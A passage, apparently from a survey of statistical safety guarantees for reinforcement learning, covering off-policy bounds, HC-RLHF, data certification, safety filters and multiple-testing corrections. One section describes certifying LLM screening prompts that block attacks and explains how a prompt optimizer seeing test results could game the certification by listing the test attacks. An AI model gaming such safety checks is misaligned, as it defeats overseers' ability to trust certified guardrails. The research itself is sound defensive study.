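| 0.5 | 190 | about 50 |
| 1 | 1.3 billion | nothing |

A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation made SPoRt's prior bound useless, but here the record still provides almost half as much evidence as it would with no shift. With a shift of half a standard deviation, it provides only as much evidence as about 50 episodes would, too few to show that ε is below 6% even if none of them contained a contact.

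A valid limit also has to allow for the largest weight that could occur. If ratios can reach 1.25, and weights therefore 108, Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 episodes is 1.3, which is useless for a probability because no probability exceeds 1. The empirical Bernstein bound can't fall below 0.09, ten times the base policy's limit. The t-test is tempting as an alternative because it uses only the weights in the sample and ignores the largest possible weight.

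The t-test can approve a dangerous policy. Suppose the base policy turns sharply in one episode in 1,000, a sharp turn always ends in the hazard, and the new policy turns sharply in half of its episodes. A test record of 1,000 base episodes has a 37% chance of containing no sharp turn. If it contains none, the estimated risk, its estimated variance and the t-test's limit are all zero, and the algorithm returns a policy that hits the hazard in half of its episodes. Hoeffding's inequality would prevent this, because it allows for the weight of 500 that a sharp turn would have. Checking the average weight would also reveal the problem, because it should be about 1 but is 0.5 in this record.

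This difficulty is much smaller for the diabetes policy. A day includes only a few meals, so the day's weight is a product of a few ratios rather than 21.

### A safety test for language models

A developer can run a new language model on test prompts without anyone acting on the responses, so collecting the data for a posterior bound does no harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) used this fact to apply the Seldonian design to training on people's judgments in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses human comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is.

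The constraint is that the average cost over all prompts stays at or below a threshold. Training uses a stricter version that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, so that the candidate is likely to pass the safety test. That test then uses a t-test to compute an upper limit on the average cost, based on prompts that the developers held back.

The experiments used three small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. One experiment checked the guarantee by training the smallest model 30 times on resampled data with δ = 0.1, and no run returned an unsafe model. If we treat the runs as independent, this gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the 10% that the guarantee allows. Every candidate passed the test, so the training produced safe candidates by this measure, but the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

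Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no safety test, at five thresholds. Both produced safe models at the three loosest thresholds, but only HC-RLHF did at the two strictest. There was only one run for each threshold. On 100 new prompts, the language model GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's responses more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It also judged them less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

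The proof assumes that the test prompts are independent, that their average cost is normally distributed, and that the mix of prompts stays the same in later use. With the 4,000 test prompts in the threshold experiment, the normal approximation is reasonable unless a few responses have extreme costs. The guarantee could stop holding if users change how they phrase harmful requests.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average of the cost model's scores. If 5% of responses cost 10 and the rest cost −1, the average is −0.45 and the language model meets a threshold of zero. The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless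 ones down. Chittepu and colleagues leave out these terms, so nothing in the training objective makes zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

### Certifying the data instead of the policy

A developer who trains a policy on recorded episodes can also run a test before the policy exists. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the data that a policy will imitate. A program learns from comparisons of short clips to score episodes for safety, and the method keeps the episodes with the highest scores. It then uses a random sample of 200 recorded episodes, each labelled only as over or within a cost budget, to certify that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over budget, with δ = 0.1.

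The test starts with the top 15% of episodes by score, which include only about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. The selection passes only if no more than about four of those 30 are over budget. The observed share must therefore be about 13% or less to certify that at most 25% of the selected episodes are over budget. The method issued certificates on only four of the fifteen simulated robot tasks.

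To check the guarantee, Haroon and Fleming drew 2,000 new labelled samples for each combination of task, scoring model and sample size they examined. The highest rate of false certificates in any combination was 0.078 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.091), below the allowed 0.1. The gap between the observed and allowed rates is unusually small, partly because they used an exact test designed for a finite pool of episodes.

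The same experiment shows that individual certificates can be misleading even when the guarantee holds. On a navigation task called PointGoal2, 6,000 samples of 200 labels each produced 283 certificates, all of them false. The guarantee held because it limits the share of all samples that lead to a false certificate, which was only 4.7%. On PointGoal1, an easier version of the task, 65% of samples led to a certificate, and about 7% of those certificates were false.

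Haroon and Fleming suggest reporting each certificate with an estimate of how often the method certifies on that task. Dividing δ by a cautious version of this estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the certificate is false. In their tests, this limit was correct wherever the method certified at least a tenth of the time. Where certificates were rarer, which is where users most need the warning, the limit was often wrong because the estimated certification rate was several times too high.

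Safe data also don't guarantee a safe policy. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were over budget, below the permitted 25%, but the policy that imitated them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. The policies trained on the selected data had average costs within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, including many where the method had not certified the data.

Haroon and Fleming also computed a posterior bound for the policies themselves, using test episodes and an empirical Bernstein limit on the average cost. This separate certificate covered ten of the fifteen tasks in every repetition. It did not cover two of the twelve tasks whose average cost was acceptable, because the limit adds a margin to the average to account for the finite number of test episodes.

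### Using the same test data again

If a candidate policy fails and the algorithm keeps testing others on the same data until one passes, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if 20 unsafe candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest fix is to divide δ among the candidates, as for repeated looks at one record. The *Bonferroni correction* divides it equally, testing each of $N$ candidates at δ/N. This raises the upper limit only modestly when tests find no violations. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the limit is 0.0030 for a single candidate, 0.0060 for 20 candidates and 0.0099 for 1,000.

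If the candidates have a natural order, the algorithm can avoid dividing δ among them. Haroon and Fleming fix a sequence of score thresholds in advance, test each one at the full δ and stop at the first failure. The method can return an unsafe candidate only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. On PointGoal1, this method produced a certificate in 65% of samples, compared with 30% for the Bonferroni correction.

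Both repairs require the list of candidates to be fixed before the test, because a learner that sees the test results can use them to design its next candidate. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for language models that screen messages and block attacks. The candidates are written instructions for the screening model, and the constraint is a maximum share of attacks that it may miss. If the program that writes the instructions saw which test attacks got through, it could list those attacks in the next set of instructions. The screening model would then block every attack in the test data without being any better at blocking new ones.

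The simpler method, CPS, generates 20 instructions using only training data, then tests them with Clopper-Pearson limits and a Bonferroni correction. One data set had 149 attacks in its test portion. An instruction tested alone could miss up to nine of them and still be certified at δ = 0.1 as having a missed-attack rate of at most 10%. When 20 instructions were tested together, each could miss only five. CPS certified no instruction in four of the twelve combinations of two data sets, two screening models and three permitted rates.

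Another method, CRISP, uses test results to guide the search but restricts how much information the search receives from them. For each new instruction, it first computes an upper limit from the training data. If that limit is too high, it rejects the instruction without using the test data. Otherwise, it also computes a limit from the test data. If the training limit is higher, CRISP reports only that limit, so the only information the search receives from the test data is that the check succeeded. If not, CRISP reports a rounded test result and records a failure. The correction divides δ among all the sequences of answers that the search could have received, and restricting the answers keeps the number of sequences small. After too many failures, no useful answer is possible and the search stops.

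CRISP certified an instruction in all twelve cases, but its certified instruction sometimes let through fewer harmless messages than the one from CPS. For one screening model and a permitted rate of 10%, CRISP's instruction let through 58% of harmless messages, compared with 84% for CPS's.

To test CRISP's guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 50 random divisions of one data set. With a permitted missed-attack rate of 20%, CRISP refused once, and the instructions from the other 49 runs all stayed within the limit on new test messages. With a permitted rate of 30%, all 50 did. Both results exceed the guaranteed 90%, but the divisions overlap, so they aren't 50 independent trials. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half the permitted rates.

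## Reinforcement learning with guarantees over a whole run

A Seldonian algorithm has to test every policy it wants to use, and each test needs fresh data or a share of δ, which is impractical for a learner that changes its policy after every episode. Some algorithms therefore use δ to limit the probability of being wrong about the environment, rather than about individual policies. They keep a set of environments consistent with the data so far and run only policies that would be safe in all of them. If the real environment stays in the set for the whole run, every policy in the run is safe, no matter how the learner chose it.

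SafeOpt does this for a single setting, where the set is the functions inside the confidence band. A policy that acts over many steps is harder to check, because the algorithm also has to compute where the robot would end up in each environment in the set.

### C-UCRL step by step

Zheng and Ratliff's C-UCRL is a fairly simple algorithm of this kind. It works with a finite number of states and actions, and it assumes that the probability of each action leading to each state is known. The rewards and costs are unknown and vary at random between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a Mars rover that has a model of how it will move but not of which places are dangerous. The policy's average cost per step, over an endless run, must stay at or below a limit $d$.

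C-UCRL works in rounds. In round $k$ it does the following:

1. It runs a base policy for $h$ steps.
2. For each combination of state and action, it averages the costs seen so far and adds a margin to get an upper limit on the true average cost. It does the same for the rewards.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest possible reward among those whose average cost stays within $d$ even if every cost is at its upper limit.
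4. It runs that policy for $(k-1)h$ steps, so the rounds get longer.

The third step has to consider only the environment in which every cost is at its upper limit. Because the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can compute the share of time $y(s,a)$ that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The policy's average cost is the sum of the costs weighted by these shares. This sum is highest when every cost is at its upper limit, so a policy that meets the safety constraint there is safe in every environment in the set.

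The margin for a combination with $N$ visits by step $t$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{SA(m+1)\pi^2t^3}{3\delta}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $m$ is the number of cost limits, and π is the number 3.14. The expression inside the logarithm comes from dividing δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single estimate based on a fixed number of visits is off by more than the margin with probability at most $6\delta/(SA(m+1)\pi^2t^3)$. But the number of visits depends on what the learner has seen, so the proof adds up the failure probabilities for every possible number from 1 to $t$. It then adds them up over all combinations of state and action and over the $m+1$ quantities, which leaves $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$ for step $t$. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, the total over all steps, however long the run, is δ.

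This total makes C-UCRL δ-safe, meaning that with probability at least 1−δ, no policy in the run exceeds the average-cost limit. This guarantee requires a wide margin. With three states, two actions, one cost limit and δ = 0.1, a state-action combination visited 100 times by step 1,000 has a margin of 0.37. Hoeffding's margin for one estimate with a fixed number of visits would be 0.11.

The learner also needs a safe base policy. Before there are any data, every upper limit is 1, so no policy can pass the third step. Even the base policy can take a long time to pass. In one experiment, three states form a loop, and the learner can stay in its current state or move to the next. The cost limit is 0.2, and the base policy moves 20% of the time. If the base policy's true average cost were 0.1, C-UCRL would have to run it for about 9,000 steps to confirm that it is safe. Zheng and Ratliff suggest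 running the base policy in the first round until it passes. Safety during that time depends entirely on the user being right that the base policy is safe.

The proof that the learner's rewards approach the best possible also requires the base policy to try every action in every state occasionally. Our robot would therefore have to drive into the hazard sometimes, though rarely enough to keep the average within its limit. The safety guarantee would still hold if the base policy never touched the hazard, because untried actions would keep an upper limit of 1, but the robot might never find a faster route.

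In the three-state experiment, C-UCRL stayed within the cost limit and approached the best safe policy, which chooses at random between staying and moving. An older algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward could not find this policy. With a multiple of 1.9 it exceeded the limit, and with 2.1 it stayed in one state forever.

### Three meanings of zero violation

C-UCRL's guarantee applies to each policy separately. Many other algorithms come with a limit on the total violation over a run, and "zero violation" can refer to at least three different totals. If $J_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, the most lenient total is

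$$\sum_k (J_k-d).$$

Here a cautious episode offsets a dangerous one. *Strong violation* replaces each negative term with zero, so cautious episodes can't offset an episode whose policy is over the limit. FlexDOME, a 2026 algorithm, is designed for this stricter total.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use a stricter one still. They give each state a cost $c(s)$ and a threshold τ, and add up the excess at every step the learner actually takes:

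$$\sum_k\sum_h \max\big(c(s_{k,h})-\tau,\,0\big).$$

Suppose the robot's limit is an average of 0.1 contacts per episode and each contact lasts one step. In one run of 1,000 episodes, half the policies never touch the hazard and the other half touch it 0.2 times per episode on average. In another run, every policy touches it 0.1 times per episode on average. For the step-wise total, each step in contact has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.

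| Total over 1,000 episodes | Half at 0, half at 0.2 | All at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With offsetting | 0 | 0 |
| Strong violation | 50 | 0 |
| Step-wise violation | about 100 | about 100 |

Both runs contain about 100 contacts, but the first total is zero for both and the second is zero for one. The robot's owner would need the step-wise total to know that the robot had hit anything.

### What a learner without prior knowledge has to pay

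Xiong and colleagues assume no safe base policy and no known safe actions, only that some safe policy exists. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise, which is the opposite of C-UCRL's presumption. It then works backwards from the end of the episode, also marking a state as dangerous if every action available there could lead to a dangerous state, as when the robot is moving too fast to stop. The learner avoids the states it has marked as far as it can.

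For episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, they prove that the step-wise violation is, with high probability, at most of the order

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2,$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the order $\sqrt{ST}$, so in the worst case no algorithm can promise much less.

The lower bound comes from measurement noise. If $S$ states share $T$ steps equally, each gets $T/S$ visits, which give too few noisy measurements to distinguish a cost that exceeds the threshold by $\sqrt{S/T}$ from one that doesn't. A learner may therefore keep visiting states with this excess, and over $T$ steps the violations add up to $\sqrt{ST}$. This total keeps growing with the length of the run, even though the violation per step shrinks towards zero.

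If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap $g$, the total stops growing and the first term becomes $S/g$. When the gap is 1, as it is for contact with a hazard, that term is on the order of one violation per state, so the robot may have to bump into each dangerous place about once to learn that it is there.

The second term makes the upper bound very loose, probably because it accounts for the robot having to discover which actions lead where. Suppose the robot's world has 100 places and four actions. Over 1,000 episodes of 21 steps, the first term is about 1,450, or 7% of all steps. The second is 17.6 million, far more than the 21,000 steps in the run. Ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until the robot has completed about 840,000 episodes.

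A learner can avoid violations from the start only if it is given some information in advance. Other work that Xiong and colleagues cite assumes a known safe action in every state, a known base policy, or partial knowledge of which states lead to which. To go beyond what is already known to be safe, the robot also needs something like SafeOpt's smoothness assumption or a model of how it moves.

### Filters that override dangerous actions

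A *safety filter* uses such a model to check every action the policy proposes and replace the dangerous ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues describe the main types, which need different kinds of knowledge, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Predictive filters simulate what the robot would do next, so they need a model of its dynamics. Filters based on control barrier functions slow the robot down as it approaches the edge of a safe region, which somebody has to know beforehand. Reachability filters compute the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. Computing this set exactly is impractical with more than about six continuous state variables, so larger systems need a neural network trained in a simulator. *Shields* are similar to filters, but engineers derive them from a simplified version of the system with finitely many states.

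Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not make the learner worse at its task in the long run, a common worry because the filter restricts exploration. They assume a perfect filter, which leaves an action alone if that action is certain to keep the robot in the largest safe set and otherwise replaces it with one that is. They prove that a learner behind this filter never violates the constraint. They also prove that any learning algorithm that would normally converge still does, and that the policy it converges to, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy. The learner needs no information about the filter, which is why they speak of a complete separation between safety and performance.

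The filter doesn't change safe policies, so the learner can still find the best one. Filtering makes any other policy safe, so the filtered policy can't do better than the best safe policy. The highest reward with the filter therefore equals the highest reward of any safe policy.

The comparison is with the best *safe* policy, so the robot still can't take the quicker route through the hazard. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes. Its safety guarantee follows directly from assuming a perfect filter, and the difficult part is building one. A filter that is too lenient allows violations, and an overly strict one prevents them but may also block the best safe route.

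Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each of two tasks. In one task the car drove to a goal past four pillars, and in the other it circled inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. It reduced violations compared with two learning methods without a filter, but some still occurred. The other filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy meant to stop the car. If the simulation didn't end in a safe stop, the filter replaced the proposed action with the fallback policy's action. There were no violations in any run with this filter.

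That result is supported by an argument, which is stronger support than five runs per task without a violation. A stationary car is safe because the pillars and walls don't move. Before each action, the filter has already found a safe way to stop, so if it rejects the next proposed action, the car can still carry out that stop. The argument requires accurate predictions, which are much easier to get for a simulated car than for a real one. The count of zero also covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had learned earlier, by trial and error in a simulator.

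Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. On the circling task, the learner with the simulating filter improved fastest and ended with the highest reward, perhaps because it collected less data from crashes and more from useful driving. The filter has to stay in place after training, since the policy may still propose dangerous actions. Wagener and colleagues designed their algorithm to avoid this dependence.

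### Sampled models instead of the worst case

C-UCRL assumes the robot's dynamics are known. If they are unknown, the set of consistent environments includes infinitely many possible dynamics, and finding the worst one for a given policy is generally intractable. Earlier methods approximated the search, but their guarantees didn't cover the approximation. Vignola and colleagues (ICML 2026) replace the infinite set with a finite random sample.

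The algorithm models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that SafeOpt uses. Before learning starts, it draws $M$ random functions from this model, each a complete hypothetical version of how the robot moves. It may run a policy only if the policy's expected cost is below a tightened limit in all $M$ versions. After each episode, it trims every version to fit inside the confidence band computed from the data so far.

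The safety proof needs just one version to be close to the truth. If one is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, a policy's expected cost in that version differs from its true expected cost by at most

$$\Delta=\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{v}\,T^2C}{\sigma},$$

where $v$ is the number of state variables, $T$ is now the number of steps in one episode, $C$ is the highest cost per step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the robot's movement. Tightening the limit by Δ therefore makes the policy safe in reality. A close version exists with probability at least 1−δ if

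$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-v(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta))}\big)}.$$

$B$ is an upper bound on the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the model's initial guess. The term $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a zero-mean random function stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The confidence band may also fail with probability δ. The theorem therefore guarantees that, with probability at least 1−2δ, every policy in the run keeps its expected cost within the limit.

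This method works for any dynamics within the norm limit $B$, and it doesn't need Tokmak and colleagues' assumption that the real system comes from the same source as the random functions. However, engineers currently have no reliable way to derive $B$. The theorem also assumes normally distributed noise and a starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under all dynamics that the prior knowledge allows.

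With two state variables, a norm limit of 3 and δ = 0.01, the formula requires at least 37,000 sampled versions even if φ is zero, and raising the norm limit to 10 increases this to about 10⁴⁴. In practice φ is not zero, because ζ has to be very small. For example, with episodes of 21 steps, two state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, keeping Δ to 0.005 requires one version to match the truth everywhere to within 0.0000008.

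Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their Gaussian process experiments and say that far fewer versions than the formula requires are enough in practice. For two state variables and δ = 0.01, 30 versions would satisfy the formula only if the norm limit were below 1.4 and φ were zero. Their main experiments also drew a new prediction at every time step instead of keeping whole functions. This is faster, but the theorem does not cover it.

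On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within the cost limit in all five runs of each. A variant that used only the model's average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks, so allowing for uncertainty mattered. Among the ways tested of drawing the 30 versions, one that drew new functions after every episode slightly exceeded the limit on the cart task, though the reported averages and spreads are consistent with a violation in only one of the five runs.

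For larger problems, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks that each learn the dynamics. They state that the theorems don't apply to this variant. They report that it stayed within its cost limits on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task.

They also ran it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The car first drove for about seven minutes with a safe but slow policy, collecting 25,000 measurements at 60 per second. It then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs, improving on the slow policy while staying within its limit. The limit applied to the energy lost in collisions and deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres, so the car could touch them and still count as safe.

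The experiments are good evidence that checking a policy against several models reduces violations, but they don't test the theorem, because it requires far more samples than any of them used.

### The safety paradox

Some algorithms use violations to learn which situations are dangerous. As the policy becomes safer, violations become rarer, so the learner's estimate of danger becomes less accurate and the next policy may be less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the *safety paradox* in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Rare rewards don't cause this problem, because a learner that gets better at earning them also sees more of them.

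Their analysis uses a function that gives the danger of a state $x$ under the current policy:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N}\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a discount factor just below 1. $F$ is close to 1 if a violation is imminent and close to 0 if it is far off. The learner estimates $F$ by averaging over $K$ trials from $x$. If $N$ has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average error relative to the true value is at most

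$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

Making the policy safer increases μ, and a second theorem shows that under certain conditions σ doesn't decrease. The bound on the error therefore rises.

The error may not rise when its upper bound does, and this bound is extremely loose. Its second term doesn't shrink with more trials, although the real error does. The table shows a simple case that can be calculated exactly, in which every step has the same chance of a violation, γ is 0.99 and the learner averages 100 trials. The middle column gives the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value.

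| Chance of a violation per step | Typical relative error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.22 | 2.3 million |

The actual error grows by a factor of 25 as violations become a hundred times rarer, so the paradox does occur in this case. But the bound grows by a factor of more than 100 million and is useless for measuring how serious the problem is.

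The second theorem also applies only to states that are far from a violation and from which the policy moves closer to one at least half the time. The first requires the average time until a violation to be finite. A robot that nearly always reaches its goal meets neither condition. A simpler argument for such a robot is that the relative error of a rate estimated from $k$ violations is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so its risk estimate has a relative error of about a third if it touches the hazard ten times in 1,000 episodes, and about 100% if it touches it only once.

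Yang and colleagues address the shortage by training a second policy that tries to cause violations. Whenever more than 95% of recent states look safe, this *dual policy* collects half of the data, without increasing the total. Its episodes differ from those of the main policy, so the algorithm reweights them with products of action-probability ratios, as in off-policy estimation. It also keeps the two policies close to prevent the weights from collapsing towards zero. On the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a collection of simulated robot tasks, they report that their method had the fewest violations of those compared, with rewards close to the best.

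This remedy suits safe deployment rather than safe exploration, because the dual policy deliberately steers the robot into the hazard. That makes sense in a simulator, but on the real robot it would cause the contacts that the constraint forbids. An algorithm that learns the dynamics, like that of Vignola and colleagues, depends much less on violations. If the hazard's location is already known, the algorithm can use every safe step to learn how the robot moves, and can predict a collision without any collisions in its data.

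## Where the gap between bound and observation comes from

Bounds on violations are usually well above the observed rates. At one setting, SPoRt's prior bound was forty times its posterior bound. SafeOpt with the true norm had no violations in 10,000 runs, although its theorem allowed about 100. A proof has to cover every case its assumptions permit, and experiments rarely produce the worst one. Most of the gap comes from four kinds of worst case.

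| Source of slack | The worst case | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | The most dangerous environment consistent with the data and assumptions | The real environment is milder |
| Time steps | Every step of an episode adds as much risk as it can | Few steps come near the hazard |
| Many policies | Every tested policy is just bad enough to count as unsafe | Many policies are clearly safe |
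| The inequality | The data vary as much as their range permits | Violations are rare, so the data vary little |

### One hundred policies, each tested once

Suppose the robot's learner produces 100 policies one after another. Each completes 1,000 test episodes without a contact, and the owner wants a 95% chance that all 100 certificates are true. Dividing the overall δ of 0.05 equally gives each policy a δ of 0.0005.

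| Calculation | Limit on each policy's ε, 1,000 clean episodes each | Limit with 100,000 clean episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit for one policy alone | 0.0030 | 0.000030 |
| Exact limit, corrected for 100 policies | 0.0076 | 0.000076 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for 100 policies | 0.062 | 0.0062 |

When no violations are observed, the exact upper limit on the violation rate is about ln(1/δ)/n. Correcting for 100 policies lowers δ from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6 and the limit by a factor of 2.5. Using Hoeffding's inequality as well raises it by another factor of eight.

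The correction matters even less when there are few statements to correct for. *SafeRestore* (2026) certifies a program that repairs industrial images and corrects for only two error rates. Dropping the correction lowered the largest bound in one test from 0.167 to 0.157, still above the target of 0.15.

If each policy has its own fresh test, dividing δ equally is only slightly stricter than necessary. If all 100 policies had an ε just above 0.0076, each would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passed would be 4.9%. The division is more conservative when the policies share test episodes, because their results then tend to be correlated. *StepCOPS* (2026), which selects among language-model policies, includes two tighter alternatives for comparison but doesn't adopt them, because neither provides the same guarantee.

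The owner could avoid the correction by committing in advance to stop at the first failed test, as Haroon and Fleming did. The limit of 0.0030 would then hold for all the policies together, but each policy with an ε of 0.001 would have a 63% chance of ending the run.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a compromise for learners that never stop updating. Their method, Dejavu, trains candidates in a simulator and tests them on reweighted episodes of the policy already in use. Because the number of tests is unknown in advance, the kth test is assigned δ/(k(k+1)), and these portions sum to δ. If each test simply used its own portion, the exact limit after 1,000 clean episodes would be 0.0037 for the first policy, 0.012 for the hundredth and 0.030 for the millionth.

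Dejavu improves on this by passing a successful test's portion of δ to the next test. If the certificate is true, the test used up none of the permitted failures, and if it's false, the guarantee has already failed. In a long series of successes, each test can use about 65% of the total δ, which would keep the limit in the example near 0.0034.

An owner who can tolerate a few mistakes needs less correction. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) limits the expected number of unsafe updates, meaning those that make the policy worse. If the robot's owner accepted an average of one false certificate per 100 policies, each test could use a δ of 0.01, and the limit would be 0.0046.

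### What more data removes

More test data reduces the slack from both the inequality and the correction. With 100 times as many clean episodes, both exact limits fall by a factor of 100. The corrected limit is still 2.5 times the uncorrected one, but the difference between them also shrinks by a factor of 100. Hoeffding's limit falls only by a factor of ten, so it gets looser relative to the exact limit. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of simplified brain-circuit models, used 32 test draws. With that many draws, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.216 to the observed average, and the exact limit on a failure rate with no observed failures is 0.091. The ratio is about 2.4, compared with 13 for a single policy at 1,000 episodes.

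More data does not remove the slack that time steps add to the bound Cloete and colleagues proved for SPoRt. Even if the base policy's violation probability were known from endless testing to be exactly 0.0045, roughly the rate in its test, the bound would still reach 0.49 at a policy ratio of 1.25. Reducing this slack requires a different proof, such as one that reweights the record.

If the learner estimates the environment, more data rules out some of the dangerous possibilities. But data may never correct a limit that the user supplies. If a LoSBO user enters twice the true slope limit, the robot is allowed to move only half as far from a tested setting, however many trials it completes.

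Even when data can remove the slack, the amount required may be impractical. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to each predicted cost to allow for errors in the learned model. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $K$ episodes and $n$ visits to a combination of state and action, their theorem uses

$$u=\sqrt{\frac{S}{8n}\ln\frac{4KSA}{\delta}}.$$

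With this penalty, all policies in the run meet the cost limit with probability at least 1−δ. The factor $K$ corrects for having many policies.

In one experiment, a simulated agent on a grid of 64 squares updated its policy 30 times and collected 15,000 samples. With four actions and a δ of 0.05, spreading the samples evenly would give each pair of square and action about 59 visits and a penalty of 1.35. The theorem multiplies that penalty by a bound on how much cost a policy can accumulate, although the cost limit was only 0.1. Leaving out the correction for 30 policies would still give a penalty of 1.16. With the correction, reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 2.7 million samples.

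Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty in their proof can be so high that no policy qualifies. They replaced it with a smaller one that rises when a policy exceeds the cost limit and falls when a policy stays below it. With this penalty, no policy exceeded the limit in 100 simulated grids. The theorem doesn't cover the smaller penalty, although they say the result validates their theory. The same approach had violations on larger tasks, in about 2 of 100 episodes for a running robot and 93 of 200 for a racing car that steered from images.

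### What a low count says about a bound

A valid bound should usually exceed the observed rate, so a low rate doesn't show that the bound is wrong. If a theorem limits ε to 0.01, even 12 contacts in 1,000 episodes would be consistent with the bound. Rejecting it at the usual 5% level would require at least 16.

A low violation count doesn't confirm the reasoning behind a bound. Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with SPiDR, which trains cautiously in a simulator and deploys every new policy without testing it. Both stayed safe on all three simulated tasks. But SPiDR needed its caution setting tuned for each task, whereas Dejavu's guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. The difference would show in a new environment where nobody had tuned SPiDR.

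The gap can also be small. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, tested AI systems that decide whether a drug matches a reference product or whether to launch a new shopping feature. A language model repeatedly proposed updates to make the systems detect more real effects. Each update had to pass an exact binomial test of its false-positive rate on simulated data, with a limit of 0.0452. The highest rates among deployed versions were 0.045 and 0.044 in the two examples, and without validation they reached 0.098 and 0.183. The rates came close to the limit because simulated data were easy to generate and the updates were meant to detect more effects. A robot learner that gained speed by using up its permitted risk would also narrow the gap, even if the proof did not improve.

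A tighter posterior bound can't replace a loose prior one, because the robot has to run the policies and take the risk before the posterior bound can be computed. In the 100-policy example, the tests take 100,000 episodes. If every policy has an ε of 0.001, the owner should expect about 100 contacts during testing. For a 95% chance of no contacts in any of the 100 tests, the policies would need an average ε of about 0.0000005, roughly 1/15,000 of the certified limit of 0.0076. Even then, the tests would not certify the 101st policy without an argument that connects it to the earlier ones.

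### Counting whole runs

If a theorem guarantees with probability 1−δ that a training run will have no safety violations, testing it requires counting how many runs have a violation. Thousands of violation-free episodes from the same run can't replace more runs, because they all depend on the same early data. If an unlucky sample leads to violations in one run out of five, every episode in the other four may still be free of them.

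| Clean runs | Chance of this result if 1% of runs fail | Chance if 20% of runs fail | Upper limit on the share of runs that fail, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 26% |
| 20 | 82% | 1.2% | 14% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.001% | 5.8% |
| 299 | 5% | practically 0 | 1.0% |

Five clean runs are weak evidence that an algorithm fails in only 1% of runs. It takes about 299 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

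Few experiments come close. Researchers often call a repeated run a "seed", after the number that starts its random number generator. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper in an earlier review of deep reinforcement learning used five seeds or fewer. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tasks, uses ten as its standard. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 and counts each seed as one observation. Even when all 50 runs succeed, its 95% interval for the success probability is 92.9% to 100%.

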